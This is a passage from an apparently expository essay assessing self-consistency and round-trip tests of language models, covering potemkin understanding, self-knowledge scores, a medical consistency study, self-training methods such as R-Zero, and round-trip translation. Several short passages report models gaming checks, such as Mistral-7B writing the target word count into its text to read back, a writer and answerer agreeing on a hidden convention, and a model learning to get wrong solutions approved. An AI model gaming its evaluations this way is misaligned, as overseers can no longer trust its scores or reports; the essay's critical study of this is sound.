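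The 140 misses where the answerer seems to have failed are the strangest, because the model stated the right fact in one session and a false one in another. This happens for at least three reasons, some better supported by evidence than others.

A long explanation supplies its own cues. By the time the model writes that neap tides come at the quarter moons, it has already written about the Moon, the Sun and the spring tides. A bare question provides fewer cues. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* gave models the text of a Wikipedia article up to the point where a fact appears, and asked them to complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models could do this for 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. Without the text, and without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts.

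That gap is partly due to how storage and recall were defined. A model was credited with storing a fact if it succeeded at either of two tasks with the text, but with recalling it only if it succeeded on all four plain questions. In addition, people wrote the text, and a model's own explanation may give weaker cues.

Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of a model's own text more directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off, gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. When it reasoned first, it listed the kings in order and got the name right. The researchers then switched reasoning off again and gave the model the facts from its reasoning, leaving out the statement that revealed the answer. The model was right again. Meaningless filler of similar length didn't help. Lists of facts like this also clearly beat filler across two sets of questions.

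Some evidence points the other way. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small models for the same facts one at a time and in groups of five. For 73% to 78% of facts, a model was either right both times or wrong both times. In most of the other cases it was right when asked for the fact alone and wrong in the longer answer, the opposite of what we would expect if cues helped. Accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) likewise found that the share of true statements falls as an answer gets longer.

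These results are compatible with the cue explanation, because a model writing a free explanation can leave out whatever it doesn't recall, while the models in the study by ul Islam and colleagues had to supply all five facts. The same study found that after four correct facts in a row, the next was right 57% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Familiar topics would produce the same streaks even without cues, so the experiment on the kings of Nepal is better evidence.

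A model can also have more trouble recalling a fact when the question reverses the order in which the fact was stated. For example, an explanation might state that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the question might ask which band played its first gig there. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed it. When the model reasoned before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

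Researchers disagree about what happens inside the models. The cause is probably the order of words in training rather than a failure to understand that a relation has an inverse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that the gap between direct and reversed questions almost disappeared in models trained on facts in both orders. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that even models that do well in both directions store each direction as a separate entry. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* treats the problem as one of recall, because reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when both were multiple-choice.

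The multiple-choice result doesn't settle this, because the options turn a reversed question back into a direct one. If "Oasis" is on the list, a model can start from the band and recall where it first played, without having to recall the band from the club. Either way, in a round-trip test, direction should cause few misses in multiple-choice questions and more in questions that require the model to produce a name.

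The remaining reason is chance, because the explanation and each answer are single samples of what the model might have written. If the model gets a fact right with probability p each time, independently, it explains the fact correctly and then misses it with probability p(1 − p). That is 9% for a fact it gets right 90% of the time, and 25% for one it gets right half the time. When Gekhman and colleagues had a model answer each question 100 times from the same prompt, it answered some questions correctly on only some attempts.

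An experimenter can look for each cause among the 140 misses. Repeating the questions shows which facts the model answers inconsistently. To test for direction, the experimenter can rewrite a question so that it follows the order of the explanation. To test for cues, the experimenter can show the answerer only the part of the explanation before the sentence that contains the fact, after checking that this part doesn't reveal the answer. If the answerer then gets the question right, but doesn't when given filler text of the same length, the model had the fact and needed the context to recall it.

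## Using shorter loops to test one ability at a time

An error in the full loop can come from the explanation, the question or the answer, and finding the source takes repeated runs and a person with a reference book. A shorter loop has fewer places to go wrong. The experimenter asks a model to write something with a specific property, such as a paragraph of 56 words or a haiku. In a fresh session, the same model sees the text and judges whether it has that property. If the model says it doesn't, either the text is wrong or the judgment is. The text is usually short, so a person or a program can check which.

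This loop is a narrower test. The model can see its own text while judging it, so the loop doesn't measure recall. A model could pass every test of this kind and still contradict its explanation of the tides a day later.

### Fixing the answer before the model writes

In *Can I understand what I create?*, Tan and colleagues set the correct answer themselves before the model wrote anything. In their example, they asked the model for a paragraph of exactly 56 words. In a separate session, they gave it the paragraph and asked how many words it had. The model answered 63, which was wrong because they had requested 56.

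They ran seven models from 2023 and 2024 on seven tasks, with 100 attempts at each. Besides hitting a total word count, the models had to use a given word a set number of times, name a celebrity born on a given date, give the title and ID number of a research paper from a given month, and write a mathematics question with a given answer, a true inequality and a Python program with a given output. Three of these tasks (birth dates, mathematics and inequalities) end in a yes-or-no question, such as whether the statement is true. The averages below come from the scores for each task:

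| Model | Total word count | Three yes-or-no tasks | Other four tasks | All seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

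The paper gives Llama2-7B an average self-knowledge score of 0.47, but the model's seven scores average 0.41. (The printed averages for Mistral-7B and Gemma-1.1-7B don't match their scores either.) Either way, a small model from 2023 beat GPT-4, which averaged 0.31. On college computer science questions from MMLU, GPT-4 got 81% right and Llama2-7B got 40%, so the self-knowledge score didn't follow general ability.

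Each model answered problems it had written itself. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of its own programs only 8% of the time, compared with 84% for Qwen1.5-7B. The programming prompt asks for a "hard" problem, so GPT-4 may simply have written harder programs.

The other reason is that Llama2-7B got nearly all of its points on yes-or-no tasks, where "yes" always matches the key because the model is judging something it was told to get right. A model that answers yes to everything would score 1.00 on these tasks.

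Tan and colleagues tested for this habit by altering the statements, for example by moving a birth date back one day, so that a "yes" should become a "no". Mistral-7B accepted 92% of its original birth dates and rejected only 4% of the altered ones. The average of these two rates was between 47% and 54% for all seven models, and a model that couldn't tell the two kinds of statement apart would get 50%. The birth-date scores therefore measured little more than how readily a model says yes. For mathematics, the same average ranged from 56% to 84%, so the models could at least partly tell correct statements from incorrect ones.

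This treats the second rate as the share of altered statements that the model rejected. The paper's formula instead counts changed answers. GPT-4 accepted 24% of the intended mathematics answers and scored 0.99 on the altered ones, so under that formula it would have accepted at least 75% of the altered answers, which is hard to believe.

When a model is asked to write a paragraph of a given length and then count its words, a short script can show which step failed. Tan and colleagues compared each paragraph's true length with the requested length and with the model's count. Of GPT-4's 100 paragraphs, 8 had the requested length, and GPT-4 counted none of the 100 correctly. Its count matched the requested length three times, but each time the paragraph was actually a different length.

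The script also revealed a false improvement. When the researchers told the models to assume they were experts in counting, GPT-4's score rose from 0.03 to 0.19 and Mistral-7B's from 0.00 to 0.63. But Mistral-7B wrote no paragraph of the right length and counted none correctly. It had started putting the requested number in the text, with sentences like "This paragraph, my friends, consists of precisely 58 words," so it could read the number off in the second session.

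Tan and colleagues also tried tests that compare two answers without fixing the correct one in advance. For example, they asked for the fifth word of a paragraph, then added a word at the beginning and asked for the sixth. Llama2-7B gave the same word both times in 99% of cases. But when the researchers replaced the fifth word with one of their own and asked for it, Llama2-7B never got it right. Presumably it had been giving the same wrong word twice, which comparing the two answers would not reveal.

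### Making an example and then classifying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) applied a shorter loop to concepts. In the paper, a model has "potemkin understanding" when it answers the questions that would convince us a person understood a concept, but gets the concept wrong elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

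Their 32 concepts come from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. One is slant rhyme, a near rhyme such as "shape" and "keep". Each of nine models wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept, 2,880 in total. In a separate query, the model saw each one and judged whether it was an example. The incoherence score is

incoherence = 2 × (number of mismatches) / (number of judgments)

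so perfect agreement gives 0 and guessing gives 1.

The non-examples catch models that tend to say yes. A model that accepts everything gets all the non-examples wrong, which is half the total, so its incoherence score is 1. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues had already pointed out this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (2023). They also used non-examples for some tasks, and for others they showed the model two options in random order. In their tests, GPT-4 agreed with itself 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That would be an incoherence of about 0.48. Its agreement was 95% on trivia questions and 52% on a task about conflicting instructions.

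Mancoridis and colleagues found an overall incoherence of 0.22, meaning that 11% of judgments didn't match. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 overall and 1.04 on game theory, which is slightly worse than a coin flip. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced about three fifths of all the mismatches. The other seven models scored 0.19 or less, so "incoherent" is a strong word for most of the models tested.

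Someone who knows what a slant rhyme is can find the cause of a mismatch by looking at the example. A match is less informative, because shared errors still count as matches. If a model has wrongly learned that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, it could write such poems and accept them all.

Newer models still give inconsistent answers on this kind of test, especially about non-examples. Mancoridis and Hitzig report average chance-corrected agreement of 0.89 on examples and 0.67 on non-examples for ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

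### Writing questions and grading the answers

The third design, also by Mancoridis and colleagues, is closer to the full loop because the model writes its own questions:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU. The procedure continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model writes five new questions that test the same concept.
3. It answers each new question.
4. It rewrites each answer to contain a subtle error.
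5. In separate queries, it grades the original answer and the rewritten one. It should pass the original and fail the rewritten one.

Any other verdict counts as a potemkin. The models gave such a verdict 31% of the time, which is reported as an overall potemkin rate of 0.62 because this rate is doubled too.

A critical post on LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling seems designed to make the numbers bigger, but it is the usual chance-corrected score subtracted from 1. If models give the expected verdict 69% of the time, the corrected score is 0.38, and 1 − 0.38 is 0.62. However, a reader who takes 0.62 to mean that models disagreed with themselves on 62% of verdicts will be badly misled, because the actual share is 31%.

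| Model | Incoherence | Mismatched judgments | Potemkin rate | Unexpected verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 1.5% | 0.66 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.50 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.86 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 6.5% | 0.38 | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 6.5% | 0.82 | 41% |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 8% | 0.66 | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 9.5% | 0.82 | 41% |
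| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 30.5% | 0.36 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% | 0.46 | 23% |

The two measures rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is second worst on incoherence but best on the potemkin rate. The LessWrong post notes that reasoning models are more coherent than comparable models but have similar or worse potemkin rates, and asks why. Reasoning models may produce subtler errors, which are harder for them to grade, just as o1-preview may have made the full loop harder for itself. They may also grade more strictly. Giving every model the same set of answers to grade would help separate these two explanations.

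### Is the potemkin rate a lower bound?

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that their rate is a lower bound on misunderstanding. When the grader fails an answer, the model misunderstood the concept either when it answered, if the answer was wrong, or when it graded, if the answer was right. When the grader passes a wrong answer, the model has also misunderstood something, but the procedure doesn't count it.

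Their printed example fits this argument. A model that had correctly answered a question about second cousins wrote a new one: how are two people related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers? It answered "third cousins", then wrongly rejected that answer when grading it. The answer is correct because grandchildren of two brothers are second cousins, and the children of second cousins are third cousins.

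But the argument assumes that every unexpected verdict comes from a misunderstood concept, and there are at least three other sources.

Some questions are ambiguous. If the question is when spring tides occur, the answer "at new moon" is true but leaves out the full moon. Under the grading prompt, the model should pass an answer only if it is completely correct, including the reasoning, so a strict grader would fail this one. The answerer and the grader could both understand spring tides and disagree only about how complete the answer has to be.

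Models also make random slips. A model may be able to explain correctly what a standard deviation is but drop a minus sign while calculating one. Most teachers wouldn't call that a misunderstanding, but the procedure counts it as one. Repeated runs would catch most of these slips.

The rewritten answers are probably the biggest problem, because some that are meant to be wrong will be right. Spring tides come about 14.8 days apart. If the model changes "about two weeks" to "about 15 days", the answer is still correct and a grader is right to pass it, but the procedure counts a potemkin. A model with a good grasp of tides might have managed a real error, but failing at an editing task is weak evidence that a model misunderstands the concept, particularly when the error has to be subtle.

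Suppose a model answers 100 questions perfectly. It then fails 15 of those answers for small omissions and passes 20 of the rewritten ones because they are still true. That makes 35 unexpected verdicts out of 200, or a potemkin rate of 0.35 after doubling. This is close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of 0.36, even though the hypothetical model didn't misunderstand any of the concepts.

So the rate is a lower bound only if the questions have one clear answer, slips are rare and the rewritten answers are actually wrong. Even then, the bound would be 31% of verdicts, not 62%. Reporting the two kinds of answer separately would also help. A grader that passes everything gets a potemkin rate of 1, so Gemini's 0.86 could mean that it mostly missed subtle errors rather than rejected its own correct answers.

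### Definitions and applications with outside labels

The same paper includes a benchmark that avoids most of these problems, because people or programs written for the task graded the responses. Seven models each defined 32 concepts, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. The models then had to classify examples, write new ones under constraints, and edit existing ones. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

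When the definition was correct, the models still got about 28% of classifications, 40% of the new examples and 40% of the edits wrong. The paper gives 0.55 for classification, which is doubled, and 0.40 for the other two, which aren't. (The LessWrong post halves all three, so its 20% for writing and editing is too low.)

This is much better evidence than the automated rate because the definition was right, the application was wrong, and neither judgment came from the model under test. It also shows that a low incoherence score doesn't guarantee correct classification. Qwen2-VL gave inconsistent answers on only 6.5% of its own examples, but it misclassified 33% of the labelled ones. Either its errors were consistent or the labelled examples were harder than its own.

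It's less clear that the models failed because they misunderstood the concepts. For Pareto optimality (an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing), the model had to construct a game with nine outcomes and an exact number of Pareto-optimal ones, sometimes with no payoff repeated. Many economics students who can define the term would need a few attempts. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every writing task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed no writing tasks on psychological biases. The classification task for biases used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A majority of three psychologists decided which bias each post showed, so some of the models' errors there may be reasonable disagreements.

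The researchers didn't measure how people would do on the same tasks, although their argument depends on a contrast with people. They call a set of questions a "keystone" if any person who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept, and they treat a correct definition as a keystone. The LessWrong post's objection is that students often memorise definitions without being able to use them. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address this by also requiring some correct classifications for a model to pass the keystone, and report only modest gains. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

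*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed a more general hypothesis, that models learn to produce expert-like work without needing to understand it, whereas people usually have to understand such work first. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat people at writing a response but did worse than people at choosing the right one from a list. In a second experiment, the models answered questions about their own text. The researchers kept only texts that people had judged correct, so bad writing couldn't explain a wrong answer. People answered questions about the models' texts better than the models did. The researchers assumed, but didn't test, that people would do well on questions about their own writing.

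Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, agree that we can't infer one ability from another in language models the way we do with people, because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output and the others can override a sound one. On this view, a model may explain a concept correctly using shallow mechanisms, or fail to apply it despite having a sound one, so neither result alone shows whether the model understands. The GPT-4o example seems to fit, since the model could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the failure but couldn't write the lines.

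*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how often a model correctly identifies what a character believes, feels or intends with how often it can use that to predict what the character will do. The gap is the first accuracy minus the second. The researchers report both accuracies alongside the gap, because a model that scores 95% and 93% has the same gap as one that scores 40% and 38%. They also note that predicting behaviour requires common sense and knowledge of the situation as well as of the mental state, so a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to use what it had identified.

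## Deciding what a high score shows

A low score at least leaves the experimenter with misses to investigate. A high score leaves mostly matches, and few people check answers that came out as expected. Asgari and Monteiro argue that high full-loop accuracy "validates" the test as a measure of a model's reasoning and consistency, even if some of the explanations and questions are flawed. They present this as a proof in three steps:

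1. The explanation, the question and the answer all come from the model's knowledge, K, so their common origin keeps them aligned.
2. A high score implies that f(h(g(K))) ≈ K, which means the model's knowledge is robust and self-consistent.
3. The answerer works without the explanation, so the score reflects reasoning rather than surface patterns.

The first step fails because a common origin that guaranteed alignment would make every model score close to 100%, yet the same paper treats low scores as evidence of misalignment. A common origin also makes shared errors likely. The second step doesn't follow, since the score counts matches and has no term for K. In the third step, hiding the explanation stops the answerer from copying it, but the answerer can still rely on the wording of the options, as it could in the graph theory question.

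A high score shows only that a model usually gives the answer in its key when asked in a fresh session, rather than inventing something new each time. The model could do that without reasoning well if it repeats its errors, the questions are easy, or its explanations avoid anything difficult.

### Shared errors

The model in the earlier example had 700 matches and 300 misses. Suppose an experimenter checks a random 100 of the matches against reference books and finds that 8 of the answers are false. That implies about 0.08 × 700 = 56 shared errors, although with a sample this small the real number could easily be from 30 to 100. If it is 56, then 70% of the model's answers match the key, but only about 64% match it and are also true.

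The audit also fills a gap in the earlier analysis of the misses. In that analysis, 60 misses came from false explanations that the answerer contradicted. If the 56 shared errors also began in the explanations, about 116 questions had a false explanation, and the test failed to catch almost half of them because the model repeated its mistake.

Asking the questions again wouldn't expose these errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took false answers from Qwen and Llama models, sampled 15 more answers to each question, and called an error self-consistent if all 15 agreed with the original. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. If this also holds for current models, which are much stronger, self-consistent errors will make up a growing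 share of their errors.

Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that measures disagreement between samples. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. This gap follows almost by definition, since they had selected the second group for agreement. But an experimenter who has only the model's own answers has the same difficulty detecting self-consistent errors.

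### Easy questions and safe explanations

A score of 90% means little if a much weaker model gets 80% on the same questions. The formula for chance correction gives a rough idea of how much is left, with the weaker model's score in place of the guessing rate:

(0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5

If the stronger model also got everything right that the weaker one did, it answered only half of the remaining questions correctly.

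Explanations that avoid the hard parts of a topic are harder to notice. A page on the tides can cover the Moon, the Sun, spring tides and neap tides but leave out why some coasts get only one high tide a day, or why the largest tides often arrive a day or two after the new moon. If the model doesn't know these things, no question will reveal it. A model that attempts the hard parts and gets some wrong will probably score lower, even if its explanation is more useful to a student.

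Some indirect evidence suggests that models keep to a narrow range when given no examples. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 queries each. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. The most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, scored 12.0, while a pool of only 175 existing tasks scored 20.0. Prompting with examples from across that pool raised the score for model-written queries to 29.1.

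### More consistent models and medical mistakes

In a medical setting, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models made more mistakes, which they call the consistency dilemma. We would expect the reverse if consistency were a sign of reliability.

They measured consistency with short loops of writing and judging. Each loop starts from a question in one of five benchmarks on general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. The model names the concept the question depends on, such as Bayes' rule, and the loop tests its use of that concept. With ten models, this produced 491 concepts and 3,951 instances. There are 12 tests in three families:

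| Family | What the model writes | What counts as consistent | Chance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed questions (2 tests) | A multiple-choice question, altered so that a different option is correct | Choosing that option | 20% or 25% |
| Rationales (4 tests) | An answer and reasoning that are right, wrong or incomplete, as requested | Confirming that they are as requested | 50% |
| Ontology (6 tests) | Examples or non-examples of the concept, or lists of attributes or properties | Confirming that they fit the request | 50% |

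Agreement varied a lot between tests. Corrected for chance, it averaged 0.91 when models had to recognise that they had listed a wrong attribute, 0.40 when they had to choose the "none of the above" option they had just made correct, and −0.08 when they had to recognise their own reasoning as incomplete. The results were fairly stable when the researchers ran 200 instances five times each, with an average of 92% of runs giving the most common result for their instance.

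These figures exclude cases where the model got the original multiple-choice question wrong or refused to write a deliberately bad explanation. The tests therefore measure consistency on material the model can mostly handle.

For the medical study, the researchers used 215 mistakes that clinicians had confirmed in medical conversations with language models. In one, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and asks whether it is anxiety. The model discusses anxiety and mentions emergency care only in case things get worse. For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, they calculated the share of related mistakes that the model reproduced, which gave 440 model-concept pairs. They then fitted

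logit(Y) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C

where Y is the share of mistakes reproduced, A is accuracy on medical exam questions, C is chance-corrected consistency, and logit(Y) is the logarithm of the odds, Y/(1 − Y).

The coefficient on consistency, β₂, was 1.116 (p = 0.036, with errors clustered by concept and model). So among models with the same exam accuracy, the more consistent ones reproduced more of the mistakes. An increase of 0.2 in consistency multiplies the odds of reproducing a mistake by about 1.25, which would raise a model's rate from 40% to about 45%.

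This result is striking, but there are several reasons to treat it cautiously. The association disappears within models (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66). If a model is more consistent about seizures than about asthma, that doesn't help predict which of the two it will get wrong. The result therefore depends on differences between models, and only nine models were included because a tenth, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, became unavailable during the project. With so few clusters (one per model), p = 0.036 probably overstates the evidence.

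The association also depends largely on the test of incomplete reasoning. Without it, the coefficient falls to 0.617 (p = 0.236). Mancoridis and Hitzig point out that this test resembles a common medical failure, in which a model gives roughly the right advice but leaves out when to seek urgent help. However, a model loses points for consistency on this test when it accepts its own incomplete reasoning. If this resemblance explained the association, the *less* consistent models should have made more of the medical mistakes.

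A tendency to say yes might explain the result better. In all ten tests outside the first family, the consistent judgment is "yes". This includes the test on non-examples, which, unlike the potemkin study, asks whether the text is an *invalid* example. A model that always says yes would get a perfect score on these ten tests. It might also agree with a patient who blames chest tightness on anxiety, so consistency and mistakes would rise together without one causing the other. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their study is observational and that this tendency still needs to be separated from consistency.

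So the study doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more dangerous, but it also doesn't support the assumption that consistent models are reliable. People who rely on a high round-trip score usually need that assumption to hold.

### When the score becomes a training target

All of these problems get worse if developers train a model to raise its score. If every match is rewarded, the easiest strategy is to write safe explanations and trivial questions. The question writer and the answerer could also settle on a convention, such as making the longest option correct, and match every time without knowing anything. Image-translation models trained on round trips have similarly hidden the original picture in faint patterns. The problem also occurs in a milder form without training, because an experimenter who tries twenty explanation prompts and keeps the one with the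 highest score will tend to pick one that produces safe explanations.

Shared errors also become more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training a model with a reward for agreeing with its own most common answer pushes the probability of that answer towards 1, whether or not it is true. A model that wrongly traces the name "spring tide" to the season 60% of the time would end up doing so every time. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports this kind of failure in mathematics. The model improved at first, but then the reward for agreement suddenly rose while accuracy on separate test questions collapsed.

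The initial improvement is real, though. When a model is right more often than not, its majority answer is better than a typical single answer, so the model can learn from it. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, gave a model only a topic, such as algebra word problems. One copy wrote questions, another answered them, and the majority answer was treated as correct. Models trained this way improved on tests of multiplication, algebra and programming.

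Such gains can reverse with further training. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran a similar method, R-Zero, for ten rounds on a small Qwen model. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.17 to 49.10 by the third round, then fell to 34.60 by the tenth.

R-Zero guards against easy questions by giving the question writer the highest reward when the answerer's attempts split evenly. But faulty questions also produce split answers. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero then kept only questions with moderate agreement, and 27.64% of those were valid. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and it scored 46.54. When a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, repaired the invalid questions before training, the score was 49.91.

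Their own method, R-Quest, trains the answerer to reject faulty questions and penalises the question writer for repeating itself:

| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics average, round 10 | 34.60 | 51.92 |
| Valid questions, round 10 | 49% | At least 94.5% |
| Correct majority answers on valid questions, round 10 | 2.06% | 54.69% |
| Share of the five most common question types, round 5 | 69% | 24% |

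So in R-Zero's last round, the model was training on answers that were nearly all false, even when the questions made sense. R-Quest avoided this with help from GPT-5.6-Sol, which had labelled the examples from which the answerer first learned to spot faulty questions. Answer keys can also get worse before benchmark scores do. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) estimates that the share of correct keys in R-Zero fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. In the run by Li and colleagues, scores were still rising over those same rounds.

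Other projects bring in outside information at a different point. In *SPICE* (2025) and *WIST* (2026), the question writer sees a document from the web and the answerer doesn't. This is the round-trip loop with an existing text replacing the model's explanation. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a model writes its own tasks but a code interpreter works out the answers, so the model's false beliefs can't end up in the answer key. Three copies of the model started with none of 889 test items correct and had between 59 and 83 correct after three rounds, with gains in every round. Even a little ground truth may be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations eventually learned to get wrong solutions approved, but including the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented this.

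Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, got good results without any ground truth, though their model didn't write the questions. They took existing questions in mathematics, science and programming, threw away the answers, and had a model write up to eight solutions to each. The same model then checked every solution in three ways:

- It guessed the question from the solution and compared its guess with the real question. Lee and Liang call this cycle consistency, the requirement that a transformation followed by its inverse return the original.
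- It looked for factual and logical errors.
- It judged whether the solution was complete and correct.

A solution had to pass each check five times out of five. The model then trained on the first accepted solution to each question.

For the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on one mathematics competition and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another. The abstract gives the gain as 16.7 points, which is the sum of the two gains; their average is 8.4. The gains of 11.1 points in science and 8.3 in programming are also sums, with averages of 5.6 and 4.2.

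The checks clearly mattered in programming, where training on unchecked solutions lowered both test scores. The evidence is weaker in mathematics, where unchecked solutions gave an average gain of 2.4 points. One combination of sample size and strictness gave a gain of 8.4 points, but the other eight gave between 1.5 and 4.4, so some of the 8.4 may be luck.

The first check wouldn't catch a shared error. From the answer "it is named after the season", a model can easily guess that the question was about the name "spring tide", so the false answer passes. The other two checks might catch it, but only if the model judges the claim better than it recalled it. Lee and Liang warn that their method can reinforce systematic mistakes. They avoided the worst of R-Zero's problems because the model couldn't make the questions easier or stranger, and they trained it on one batch of solutions rather than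 on targets that kept changing.

### What to check before trusting a high score

Anyone who wants to rely on a high score should first audit the matches, as in the audit that found 8 false answers in 100. The sample should be random and spread across topics, and the checker should use a reference source rather than another model. Even if 100 checks find no false answers, the real rate could be about 3%, or 21 of 700 matches.

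The questions also need a minimum difficulty. One way to set it is to give them to a much weaker model and report the score separately for the ones it misses. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. If the weaker model gets 600 right, and the stronger one gets 590 of those, then the stronger one got 310 of the other 400, or 78%, which is more informative than the overall 90%. But a weak model is also marked wrong on questions whose answer keys are wrong, so the difficult group needs the closest check for errors. R-Zero illustrates the risk, because its filter selects for difficulty without checking whether the questions make sense.

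To check coverage, the experimenter needs a list of subtopics drawn up before the run from a source outside the loop, such as the headings of a textbook chapter. If the chapter on tides has twelve headings and the questions touch seven, a score of 90% applies only to those seven. Counting the questions or comparing their wording isn't enough. In R-Zero's fifth round, a check based on shared words split the most common type of question into 22 apparently different groups.

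Finally, a model from a second family should answer the same questions, and someone should look up the answer wherever it disagrees with a match. This finds fewer shared errors the more often the two models make the same mistakes, and the evidence on how often they do varies. When one Qwen model made a self-consistent error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. At that rate, the second model would disagree on about 51 of the 56 shared errors in the example, but it would disagree on only about seven at the 87% rate of matching wrong answers in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*.

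The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes questions that the Llama model got right, while the second covers only cases where the models were wrong. Multiple-choice questions also offer fewer ways to be wrong. Still, the second figure is a good reason to do the audit, especially as models with different names can belong to the same family. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one of them built on an earlier language-only model, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

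## Learning from round trips in translation, code, documents and images

The explanation loop shares its name with older tests that really do come back to where they started. A round trip is a transformation followed by its inverse, such as translating a sentence into French and back, or compressing a file and decompressing it. If F is the transformation and G is its inverse, a perfect round trip satisfies

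G(F(x)) = x

for every starting point x. The experimenter chooses x, so at the end there is a known original to compare the result with.

The explanation loop has no such original. It starts with a topic name and ends with a few answer letters, which nobody can turn back into the explanation. The questions cover only a few selected facts, so answering them isn't the inverse of explaining.

The older tests are still useful for comparison because researchers have had much longer to find out how they fail and have checked several of them against outside measures of quality.

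### Translation

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) traces round-trip translation to a 1970 paper by the psychologist Richard Brislin, which established it as a way to validate translations. By 2005, people were using it to try out free translation websites. Specialists distrusted the method, but Somers knew of no published results showing that it failed, and set out to provide some in *Round-Trip Translation* (2005).

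Round-trip translation of a single sentence or phrase can make a good translation look bad or a bad one look good. One website translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into acceptable Italian, then brought it back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". Nearly all the errors arose on the return trip. In another case, "tit for tat" became "melharuco para o tat" in Portuguese, a meaningless phrase that contains the name of a bird and leaves "tat" untranslated. It still came back as "tit for tat".

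Errors like these might average out over a longer text, so Somers tried four texts of about 100 sentences each, two from French tourist websites and two from European Parliament debates. Five systems each translated every text and then translated their own output back. Somers compared the forward translation with an existing translation, and the round trip with the original, using BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a text shares with a reference.

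Across the 20 translations, the correlation between forward and round-trip BLEU scores was −0.04. For two of the texts, the system with the best forward translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip. The F-score, another measure of word overlap, gave a correlation of 0.61 on the same translations, which Somers still considered far too weak to be useful.

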